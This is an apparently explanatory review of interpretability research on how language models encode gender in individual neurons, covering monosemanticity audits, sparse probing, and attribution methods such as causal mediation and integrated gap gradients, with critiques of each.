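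He says the circuit that spreads a car detector over dog neurons lacks a later neuron that reads the combination back out, which superposition would require. He knows of no other published example. This weakens a famous piece of evidence for superposition in image models, but it doesn't affect the mathematical result that networks can benefit from overlapping directions.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. This shows that the parts of such a neuron can be separated, but it doesn't show how they came together, because a concept and its offshoot can also be separable.

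### The audit and its follow-up

The main result for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These categories add up to about 100 per cent, and none is for poles with two unrelated jobs. Any such poles must therefore be among those not yet understood or counted in one of the other two categories.

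He warns that the share of neurons with a single function depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one treats as a single concept. One neuron's strongest activations concern the Titanic, but weaker ones extend to other voyages and to steam engines. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures nearer to 97 per cent.

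A more detailed study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. Its five authors, including Cammarata, were all from Goodfire. The study examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The feed-forward layers of such a model contain many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts. Language-model agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. According to its description, one neuron fires on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about wealth inequality.

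The researchers then tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They then replaced the missing activations with ones that a language model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that any simulation could have repaired, for strong activations.
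- A language model used the description to write new text. Some of this text activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The repair test is the most informative of these because it checks whether a description captures the activity that the rest of the model uses. The 95 per cent figure is easier to achieve than it sounds, because even a poor description can separate most of a neuron's passages from random text. "Economics and politics" would do this for the percent-sign neuron. A harder test would use percent signs in articles about interest rates or, for a supposed "she" neuron, sentences with "he" or sentences about male nurses. The text-writing test confirms that the description contains a strong trigger, but the neuron can have others that the description omits.

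Tigges and colleagues also changed how they counted meanings. They traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later neurons it affected, then grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

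This method could make a gender neuron appear to encode one concept where a social scientist would distinguish two. If "sister" and "nurse" both activate a neuron, and the same later neurons use its output to promote "she", the two words have much the same role in the model's computation. They may well belong to one mode, although "sister" is female by definition and "nurse" is linked to women by a stereotype.

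### Can we ignore weak activations?

Interpreting a neuron only from its strong activations is safer if the weak ones have little effect. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the experts for each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error.

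In each of the four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An analyst can also ignore a smaller proportion of activations as weak in these models than in the one Goodfire tested. In that model, Goodfire's test left alone an expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted it, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8 to about 18 per cent.

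An average over all text can also hide a large effect on a few predictions. Gendered pronouns are a small fraction of tokens, so removing weak activations could alter many pronoun predictions but barely change the overall error. An analyst studying gender would need to run the test on gendered predictions.

Examples can also mislead in mixture-of-experts models, because a neuron in an expert only receives the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If those tokens are already similar, the neuron's strongest examples will look similar whatever the neuron detects. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's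 identity, or tested the 90 per cent claim, for which it plans a separate study.

### What counts as one job

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The definition is flexible because it allows related offshoots, and an imaginative reader can connect most pairs of concepts. Cammarata's search for a hidden connection succeeded with the "pr" neuron, where decoding the text provided an independent check. Many proposed connections have no such check, so the result depends partly on the reader's ingenuity.

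According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda also doubts that researchers can guarantee they fully understand what a neuron does, though he accepts that they may understand part of it. A neuron with a clear meaning on its own may have a different effect in combination with others.

The audits' results depend heavily on the standard used. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has also re-examined GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, with modern tools.

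| Audit | Unit | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neuron | Description captures over half the variance | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neuron | One main meaning | About 70% of 500 sampled |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron pole | One main job, with related offshoots allowed | About 90% |

The first two rows concern the same network, so cleaner neurons in modern models can't explain the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent. The rise must come from better tools, the change of criterion, or both. Separating these causes would require rerunning the 2023 simulation with the newer descriptions. Sampling error is about four percentage points either way for 500 neurons, which is too small to matter much.

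The remaining rise, to 90 per cent, may partly reflect a better model, but the unit also changed, because the 90 per cent counts poles rather than whole neurons. A neuron with men's names at one pole and legal terms at the other counts as two clean poles. If 90 per cent of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 per cent of neurons have one job at each pole, and the two jobs may still differ. thezvi also rejects the direct comparison of 1.7 with 90 per cent, but judges the essay a solid contribution.

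Researchers elsewhere have found some support for the broader claim that strong activations are interpretable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found the top activations of neurons about as interpretable as those of features learned by a second network. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with a neuron contributing different concepts in different texts.

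One of their examples shows that the number of concepts a neuron seems to encode can depend on whether one counts its inputs or its outputs. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the output both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs combine computer security with the Bible, which looks like a clear case of polysemanticity, but its output has the single function of promoting a name. An automatic description of the neuron's inputs didn't mention "John".

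### A neuron for "she", nursing and ballet

Under a loose standard, the imaginary neuron from earlier would probably count as encoding one main concept, something like "feminine contexts", that extends to nursing and ballet, while under a strict standard it would encode three concepts (a pronoun, an occupation and an art form). The choice of threshold could hide this disagreement, because if both sides looked only at the top 1 per cent of tokens, they would see only "she" and agree that the neuron encodes one concept.

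More examples could narrow down what the neuron detects. The table shows where each of three possible explanations predicts a strong activation by the end of a phrase.

| Phrase | Detects a female person | Expects a feminine word soon | Detects "she", nursing and ballet separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My sister" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The nurse said that" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "He is a nurse" | No | No | Yes |
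| "The theatre built a stage for ballet" | No | No | Yes |

A neuron that matched the middle column would have a single, easily stated function, so it would rightly count as clean under a loose standard. But it would also encode a stereotype, because it would treat a nurse of unspecified gender as probably female. Someone trying to remove this bias would still find it entangled with factual information, since the same activity would help the model choose "she" after "sister". So even if 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main function, that function may combine factual and stereotypical information about gender.

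Recursive generalization could plausibly explain how such a neuron develops. The neuron might first learn to respond to "she" and then to words that often appear nearby, including "nurse" and "ballet". Researchers could look for this sequence in Olmo, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints from many points in its training. If the neuron responded to "she" long before it responded to nursing, that would fit Cammarata's account. If it responded to both from the beginning, two other explanations would become more likely: an accidental link in the random starting weights, or a single feature for feminine contexts.

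## Probing: how much gender can be read from one neuron, a few, or many

Probing starts from a concept and looks for neurons that carry information about it, the reverse of reading a neuron's examples to find its concept. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. To probe for gender, a researcher runs a model on texts about people whose gender is known, records the activations, and trains a classifier to predict gender from them. If the classifier succeeds on people who weren't in its training data, the activations contain information about gender.

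An ordinary probe can draw on every neuron in a layer, so it can't show which of them carry the information. A k-sparse probe may use at most $k$ neurons:

$$P(\text{female}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j a_j, \qquad |S| \le k$$

Here $S$ is the chosen set of neurons, $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and training sets the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$. Choosing $S$ is hard because a layer with 16,384 neurons contains about 134 million pairs. Researchers therefore usually score each neuron separately, for instance by how much its average activation differs between women and men, and train the probe on the $k$ neurons with the highest scores.

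They then raise $k$ and measure how the accuracy changes. If one neuron does as well as the whole layer, that neuron is enough to read the property. If accuracy starts near chance and climbs slowly, the information is spread over many neurons.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, did this for more than 100 features in seven models from the Pythia family, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). The table gives averages over all models and features, using the best layer for each.

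| Neurons used | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in average activation | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Chosen at random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |

One well-chosen neuron does nearly as well as eight. But random neurons do steadily better as more are added, so weak information about these features must be common. The baseline F1 score for gender is 0.67, which a classifier would get by calling everyone female. Half the people in the dataset were women, so its precision would be 0.5 and its recall 1.

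### People's gender in Pythia

For this dataset, Gurnee and colleagues took the names of real people from Wikidata and found 6,000 passages that mentioned them. They cut each passage off at the end of the name and used only the activations on the surname, because first names are strongly associated with gender. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the model's attention layers can copy information from "Mary", or from a "she" earlier in the passage, to the position of the surname.

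Some individual neurons in the largest model coded for a person's gender, and others coded for whether the person was alive. Facts about people generally needed fewer neurons in larger models, but some other features needed more. For example, a small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, so no single neuron predicts capitals well.

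The labels in this dataset record factual gender, but a probe can predict them correctly from a stereotype. If most of the nurses in the sample were women, a neuron for nursing would help to predict "female". Gurnee and colleagues ran into a similar confusion with neurons that seemed to respond to the names of particular kinds of athlete. When they averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, most turned out to respond to a whole sport, and the ice hockey neuron looked more like a neuron for Canada. For gender, a researcher could test the probe on male nurses and female engineers, where the stereotype gives the wrong answer.

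If a probe predicts a property better from three neurons than from one, that doesn't necessarily mean superposition either. Suppose the property is "living female footballer". A model might have one clean neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. A probe would predict the property badly from any one of these neurons and well from all three, even though none of them mixes unrelated concepts.

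High scores can mislead too, because the test set contains only the examples that the researcher chose. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet fewer than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. The gap could be much larger for gender. A neuron that fired on 95 per cent of women's surnames, 5 per cent of men's and 1 per cent of all other tokens would have an F1 score of 0.95 on a balanced set of surnames. But if women's surnames made up one token in 1,000 of ordinary text, they would account for only about 9 per cent of its activations.

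### Compound words and the early layers

The study's clearest evidence of superposition comes from compound words rather than gender, and it shows how badly a probe can mislead in a model's early layers. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something different when they appear separately. They looked for neurons that fired on "social security" but not on "social" or "security" in other combinations, and found many that separated the cases almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

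The model can still tell the phrases apart by combining neurons. Three neurons in one layer each responded to "social security" and to a different set of other things, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among neurons found in a real language model.

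Compound words suit this arrangement because only one can end at any token, so no two need the same neurons at once. Judging by the toy models, gender seems a poor candidate because it accompanies almost every subject. But a neuron that mainly encodes gender could still encode a few rare phrases too, and a random sample of text would probably miss them.

Judging by the weights, this kind of mixing is concentrated in about the first quarter of the layers. Neurons there have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which would keep a neuron inactive unless it receives several weak signals at once. A simplified model of superposition predicts this pattern, though Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it could have another cause. If Llama is similar, the neurons that You, Nikeghbal and Diesner found, mostly in its first one to three layers, are especially likely to respond to many things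 besides gender.

### Grammatical gender across languages

Earlier probing studies looked at grammatical gender. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) asked how few numbers in a word's vector are needed to recover its grammatical properties. They compared multilingual BERT, which gives a word a different vector in each sentence, with fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, across 36 languages.

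Testing many sets of dimensions normally means training a new probe for each. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions one at a time would have taken around 38,400 probes for a single property. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided this by fitting a Gaussian distribution to each gender's vectors, with an average for every dimension and a covariance for every pair. To test a smaller set, they needed only the averages and covariances for those dimensions.

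They also preferred mutual information to accuracy, since accuracy can look impressive when one category is common. In Latin, for example, their probe was right a little over 65 per cent of the time, which is what always guessing the commonest value would achieve. Mutual information measures how much uncertainty the vector removes:

$$\mathrm{MI}(V;H) = \mathrm{H}(V) - \mathrm{H}(V \mid H)$$

$\mathrm{H}(V)$ is the uncertainty about the gender before seeing the vector, and $\mathrm{H}(V \mid H)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their difference divided by $\mathrm{H}(V)$ gives a score from 0 to 1. Averaged over all properties and languages, two dimensions of fastText scored 0.306, about twice BERT's score. With 50 dimensions, the two models scored nearly the same. Roughly 10 dimensions were enough for fastText and 35 for BERT. Gender was one of only three properties that BERT encoded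 better than fastText, perhaps because a nearby article or adjective often shows a noun's gender.

The "neurons" in these papers are positions in BERT's final-layer vector, not hidden units of a feed-forward layer. There is less reason to expect features to line up with these positions than with hidden units, and rotating the vector could change how many positions are needed to read gender.

Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, used similar probes to test whether grammar is encoded in the same dimensions across languages. For each language, they selected the 50 most informative dimensions for a property and counted how many appeared in another language's list. On average across properties, two languages shared about 10 of the 50 dimensions (20 per cent). Two random lists of 50 from 768 dimensions would share about three.

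For gender, they compared 378 pairs of languages. The overlap was statistically significant in 15 per cent of pairs in multilingual BERT, 32 per cent in the smaller version of XLM-R, and 19 per cent in the larger version. Grammatical number was shared more widely, with significant overlap in 40 to 74 per cent of pairs. Related languages and languages with more training text tended to share more.

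Some dimensions in these models help with gender in several languages, but the study found no reliable overlap for most pairs of languages. This doesn't prove that the models encode gender in different dimensions for those languages. If 200 dimensions carry much the same information, a search for the best 50 could select mostly different ones for French and Russian.

### Faces: when a few units suffice but every unit contributes

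Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021) showed in *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* that a small set of units in a face-recognition network can be sufficient even when the information is spread across all of them. The network had learned to identify people from 5.7 million photographs and described each new face with 512 units. The researchers tested these units for information about identity, gender and viewpoint (how far the head is turned from the camera), using 22,248 images of 3,531 people.

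They first measured how much of the variation in each unit's response each property explained. Then they deleted units from the description at random, keeping between 2 and 256, and repeated the tests.

| | Identity | Gender | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of a unit's variance explained | 69.1% | 0.45% | 0.20% |
| Highest share in any unit | 76.1% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Units with a significant effect | 100% | 71.5% | 54.7% |
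| Performance with all 512 units | AUC about 1.0 | 91.1% correct | Within 7.35 degrees |
| Effect of deleting units | AUC still 0.80 with 4 units | Steady decline | At chance with 32 units |

AUC is the chance that the network's responses to two photographs of the same person are more alike than its responses to two photographs of different people, so guessing scores 0.5. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020), a preprint of the same work, reported an AUC of 0.95 for 16 units. Any 16 of the 512 units would do, because they all separated people well and their responses were almost uncorrelated. It would therefore be wrong to call one set of 16 "the identity units".

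The shares of variance explained by identity and gender aren't quite comparable. Because there are 3,531 people, identity would explain about 16 per cent of the variance by chance alone, while gender, with two categories, would explain almost none. Each person's recorded gender was also the same in every photograph, so the identity figure already includes whatever gender explains. Even so, gender had a tiny effect on a typical unit.

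Signals this weak can give 91 per cent accuracy when many units are combined. If gender explains 0.45 per cent of a unit's variance, the unit's averages for men and women are about 0.14 standard deviations apart. A classifier that used only this unit would be right about 53 per cent of the time on equal numbers of men and women. If 512 such units were independent and normally distributed, combining them would separate the averages by about 3.1 standard deviations and give about 94 per cent accuracy. The actual 91 per cent is close to this estimate, as we would expect from a property spread thinly over almost the whole layer.

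Parde and colleagues then used principal component analysis to look for directions across all the units. This method finds the direction along which the descriptions of faces vary most, then the next, and so on. Identity was mainly in the first 150 or so directions, gender between roughly the 150th and the 200th, and viewpoint after that. Each individual unit was about equally similar to the directions for all three, so every unit mixed properties that were largely separate across the population. A second network with a different design gave the same result.

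This is striking evidence against gender neurons, but it may not apply to the feed-forward neurons of a language model. The face network compares two images by the angle between their descriptions, so, as in the two-neuron example, nothing favours neurons that each encode a single concept. Gurnee and colleagues found that individual neurons in Pythia's early layers predicted compound words better than random combinations of neurons did, so the axes of individual neurons do have some special status there.

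### Information that the network may not use

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, raised two objections to this kind of work. One is that studies often judge a ranking of neurons by how well a probe performs with the top few, but the result depends on the quality of the probe as well as the ranking. A poor ranking can therefore beat a good one if it is paired with a better probe.

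Probe weights are a particularly doubtful guide to how informative each neuron is. If two neurons carry the same signal, the probe may divide the weight between them, so both may rank below a less informative neuron that has no duplicate. Stańczak and colleagues (2022) acknowledge a related mismatch in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*. Their aim is to find which parts of the model encode a property, but they compare probes by how much information they extract.

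Using the same classifier for every ranking removes much of this problem. Gurnee and colleagues did this for five ways of choosing neurons, and the average F1 scores for a single neuron were all between 0.818 and 0.832. They also used an algorithm that can prove it has found the best small set, but it considered only the 50 most promising neurons in a layer and often ran out of time.

Antverg and Belinkov's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a probe finds information the activations encode, but the network may not use it. A probe trained on activations takes no account of a neuron's output vector. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 for women and 0 for men, and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the score for "she". Neuron B averages 0.6 for women and 0.4 for men, with a lot of noise, but each unit adds 5. A probe would rank A first, even though changing a man to a woman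 raises the score for "she" by only 0.1 through A and by an average of 1 through B.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the neurons they had found for facts about people mattered to the models. They gave the models a few worked examples, then switched off individual neurons while the models classified people by gender, occupation and whether they were alive. This had very little effect. They suggest that the models may have computed the fact earlier, so that these neurons merely respond to it, or that other neurons carry the same information and make up for the loss. Because of this second possibility, the small effect doesn't show that a neuron is normally unused.

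Deleting neurons that detect the language of a text had a clearer effect. In the smallest Pythia model, deleting one neuron that detects French increased the prediction error on French text by 8 per cent. In the largest model, deleting one increased it by only 0.2 per cent, so a small effect may partly reflect the size of the network.

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) began with interventions instead, using causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a particular neuron. It found that in models that predict the next word, languages share neurons for grammatical agreement. This is evidence that the models use shared grammatical neurons, though agreement isn't the same property as gender.

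The objection applies to newer work too, including You, Nikeghbal and Diesner's score from 2026, which also uses only activations.

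## Attribution scores: how neurons get credit for gendered outputs, and how the credit misleads

Attribution methods score each neuron on how much it contributed to a prediction the researcher chooses, such as "she" after "The nurse said that". A probe, by contrast, can find gender in a neuron that has no influence on the model's predictions. Four attribution methods have shaped the work on gender. Each compares the model's normal behaviour with some alternative, and the choice of alternative largely determines which neurons score highest.

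### Carrying over one activation

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies mediation analysis, a technique from medical statistics, to language models. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects their illness. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect on the illness from its effect through the aspirin. In a language model, a word in the prompt corresponds to the drug and a neuron to the aspirin.

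They measured bias as $y$, the probability of the unexpected pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one. After "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of 3.1 per cent to "he" and 22.4 per cent to "she", so $y$ was 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", "he" rose to 31.5 per cent and "she" fell to 2.4 per cent, so $y$ was 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in $y$, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

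To score a neuron $z$, they went back to the nurse prompt and changed only that neuron's activation, setting it to the value it had in the "man" prompt. The average result over many prompts is the neuron's indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_{\text{nurse},\; z \,=\, z_{\text{man}}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1\right]$$

If the change raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, the neuron would score 0.5. For a stereotypically male job such as "doctor", the activations were carried over from "woman" and the ratio was inverted.

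The total effect in the small version of GPT-2 averaged 112 across 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. In an untrained copy with random weights it was 0.12, so the association comes from training. The effects looked concentrated in a small share of neurons, since changing the top 4 per cent together had as much effect as changing all of them. Of these top neurons, 57 per cent were in the word embeddings (layer 0) or the first layer after them.

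This concentration is less remarkable than it sounds. The "neurons" here are positions in the running representation of the profession word, not hidden units of a feed-forward layer. Layer 0 contains only about 8 per cent of these positions, but carrying over all of them must produce the full effect, because it amounts to replacing the word "nurse" with "man". It is still surprising that half as many positions were enough.

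The individual scores also add up to much less than the joint effect. In GPT-2 small, the effects of changing neurons one at a time sum to 4.0, compared with 112.3 for changing them all at once. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another. But some of the gap arises because the scores measure proportional changes, which multiply rather than add. A hundred neurons that each raised the ratio by 5 per cent would have scores that sum to 5 but a joint effect of about 130, even if none of them influenced any other.

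### Does a smaller effect mean less bias?

In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small after two treatments intended to reduce bias. The first, counterfactual data augmentation, continues training on text with the gendered words swapped. The second increases dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so weakens learned associations. Jeoung and Diesner also fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset.

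| Version of GPT-2 small | Total effect | After toxicity training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.87 | 0.12 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 2.05 | 0.12 |
| Dropout | 1.86 | 0.09 |

The effects were concentrated in the models' first two layers, where neurons also changed most after fine-tuning. The layers containing the most influential attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) differed between versions. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that fine-tuning may debias the models further.

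The total effect can't support that conclusion on its own, because it compares a stereotype with a fact. A model that had no stereotype about nurses but still associated "man" with "he" would have a ratio of 1 for "nurse" and about 13 for "man", giving a total effect of 12. A total effect near zero means the model treats "nurse" and "man" almost alike. The fine-tuned models scored about the same as the untrained network of Vig and colleagues, so they may have lost much of their ability to choose pronouns.

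These effect sizes also need caution. The original model's overall effect, 2.87, is lower than its effect for either stereotypically male professions (3.96) or stereotypically female ones (30.2), and far below the 112 that Vig and colleagues found with more templates. Other measures of bias gave conflicting results for the same treatments. Data augmentation lowered GPT-2's preference for stereotyped sentences on the CrowS-Pairs test from 56.9 to 55.0 per cent, where 50 is neutral. But it raised the effect size from about zero to 0.86 on one of the SEAT tests, which measure associations between gender and topics such as careers and the arts.

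The same problem affects the scores of individual neurons. A neuron can have a high indirect effect because it encodes the factual gender of "man", the stereotype about "nurse", or both. It could also score high because it responds to medicine, since "nurse" and "man" differ in more than gender.

### Integrated gradients for one neuron

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as a neuron's activation changes. It can be close to zero even for a neuron that strongly affects the output. Suppose the probability of "she" is $1/(1+e^{-4a})$, where $a$ is the neuron's activation. When $a$ is 1, the probability is 0.98, and a small change in $a$ barely moves it. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives a score of only 0.07, yet removing the neuron by setting $a$ to 0 would lower the probability to 0.5.

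Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients on the way from a baseline to the actual activation. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) applied the method to single feed-forward neurons to find those that help a model recall facts. With zero as the baseline and $\bar a$ as the actual activation, the score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(a) = \bar a \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a)}{\partial a}\, d\alpha$$

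Here $P(a)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is $a$. In the example above, the score is 0.48, the full difference between 0.98 and 0.5.

When only one neuron's activation changes, the integral equals $P(\bar a) - P(0)$, the probability lost by setting the neuron to zero. Ablating the neuron gives the same number more directly. Gradients save time when a researcher scales a whole layer at once, because a single backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron. But each neuron's score then also depends on how the others change.

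### Scoring the gap between two groups

A neuron that raises the probability of "female" may raise that of "male" just as much, for instance because it detects that a word for gender comes next. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, therefore replaced the probability of one answer with the gap between two. They call the method integrated gap gradients:

$$\mathrm{IG}^2(a) = \bar a \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\, \left|P_1(\alpha \bar a) - P_2(\alpha \bar a)\right|}{\partial a}\, d\alpha$$

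$P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities of the two groups, and in practice a 20-step sum replaces the integral. Suppose that "female" has a probability of 0.4 and "male" 0.3, and that zeroing a neuron lowers these to 0.2 and 0.1. Ordinary integrated gradients gives the neuron a score of 0.2 for each answer. The neuron's gap score is zero, because the gap stays at 0.1.

However, the absolute value hides which gender the model prefers. If zeroing a neuron changed the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.5, the model's preference would reverse, but the neuron's score would again be zero. A positive score shows that a neuron widens the gap, but not which gender it favors.

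Liu and colleagues used prompts such as "The Gender of this lonely person is ___", with 600 adjectives that express a judgement. In FairBERTa, a model trained on text altered to reduce stereotypes, zeroing the neurons they found reduced the gap between "female" and "male" by 23 per cent for prompts with negative adjectives. Doubling the neurons' activations increased it by 29 per cent, while changing the same number of random neurons made little difference. Most of the gap remained after zeroing, so that part must have come from elsewhere in the model.

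They then tested whether deletion removes bias, using StereoSet, a collection of sentences that are stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or nonsensical. The stereotype score $S$ is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers the stereotyped sentence to the anti-stereotyped one, and 50 is ideal. The language score $L$ is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful sentence to a nonsensical one, and 100 is ideal. The combined score is $L \times \min(S, 100-S)/50$. For comparison, they also zeroed every neuron that ordinary integrated gradients found for either group.

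| Model | Neurons zeroed | Stereotype score | Language score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 56.9 | 87.3 | 75.2 |
| | Found by gap | 52.8 | 86.6 | 81.8 |
| | Found for either group | 51.0 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| RoBERTa | None | 62.5 | 91.7 | 68.9 |
| | Found by gap | 57.4 | 91.4 | 77.8 |
| | Found for either group | 53.8 | 30.6 | 28.3 |
| FairBERTa | None | 58.6 | 91.9 | 76.1 |
| | Found by gap | 53.4 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
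| | Found for either group | 52.3 | 37.4 | 35.7 |

Deleting neurons scored by the gap brought all three models closer to neutral and barely reduced their language ability. The cruder deletion brought them closer still, but the resulting models usually scored nonsense above sensible answers. This is good evidence that the gap is a better target than either answer alone, although the cruder method may also have deleted more neurons. StereoSet covers race, religion and professions as well as gender, so the table doesn't isolate the effect on gender.

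In BERT, the method found an average of 1.09 neurons per case for gender, compared with 14.57 for ethnicity. Liu and colleagues kept every neuron that scored at least a fifth as much as the highest-scoring one, so they always kept at least one. An average close to one means that the second-highest neuron usually scored less than a fifth as much as the highest. It doesn't show that BERT has a single gender neuron, nor does it show how much of the gap the highest-scoring neuron explains or what else that neuron does.

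### The log-probability increase

Methods that rerun a model for each neuron are slow. Llama-7B has 483,328 neurons if we include those inside its attention heads. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, proposed a score that needs only one run. It applies the logit lens to the running representation $x$ before and after adding a neuron's contribution, which is its activation $a_k$ times its output vector $v_k$:

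$$\mathrm{Imp}(k) = \log p(w \mid x + a_k v_k) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

Here $w$ is the chosen next word. The score takes account of competing words, which matters because raising every word's score equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose four words have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 before the model converts them into probabilities. Adding 3, 1, 1 and 1 to these scores has the same effect as adding 6, 4, 4 and 4. In both cases, the first word's probability rises from 3 to 20 per cent.

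The logarithm gives neurons in earlier layers a better chance of getting credit. The probability of the right word rises mostly near the end of the network, so in Llama-7B the top-scoring neurons were in layers 23 to 31 when scored by the plain increase in probability, and from layer 17 onwards when scored by the increase in its logarithm. A neuron's logarithmic score still depends on how probable the word already is. Once "she" has a probability of 90 per cent, no later neuron can score more than 0.11 for it, however strongly it promotes the word.

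Yu and Ananiadou compared this score with seven other quick ones on questions about languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers and months. For each question, they zeroed the ten feed-forward neurons with the highest scores. In Llama-7B, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 21.5 to 9.2 per cent. When they instead zeroed the neurons with the largest activations, the probability rose slightly, to 22.9 per cent. They didn't compare the score with causal mediation or gradients, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

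The score covers only a neuron's direct contribution to the output. Neurons in early layers often work by activating later ones, so Yu and Ananiadou gave them a separate score. They call the neurons that promote the answer directly "value neurons" and those that activate them "query neurons". A neuron's query score measures how well its contribution matches the input patterns of the value neurons.

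### A nurse and a guard in Llama-7B

In their later study of gender, Yu and Ananiadou used both scores to compare "The nurse is a", followed by "woman", with "The guard is a", followed by "man". They looked for neurons that ranked highly in both sentences and read those through the logit lens. Four of these neurons had clearly gendered words at both poles.

| Neuron | Positive pole | Negative pole | Activation for nurse | Activation for guard |
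|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, neuron 17 | herself, woman | himself, male | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| Layer 14, neuron 6938 | himself, male | herself, woman | −0.06 | 0.18 |
| Layer 18, head 7, neuron 56 | himself, gentleman | herself, actress | −0.41 | 0.38 |
| Layer 20, neuron 3114 | herself, mother | himself, son | 1.09 | −0.03 |

All four activations change sign between the sentences, so each neuron favours the stereotypical gender in both. The neurons in layers 11 and 14 activate at the occupation word. The neuron in layer 18 belongs to an attention head and carries the information to the end of the sentence, where the neuron in layer 20 adds to the prediction.

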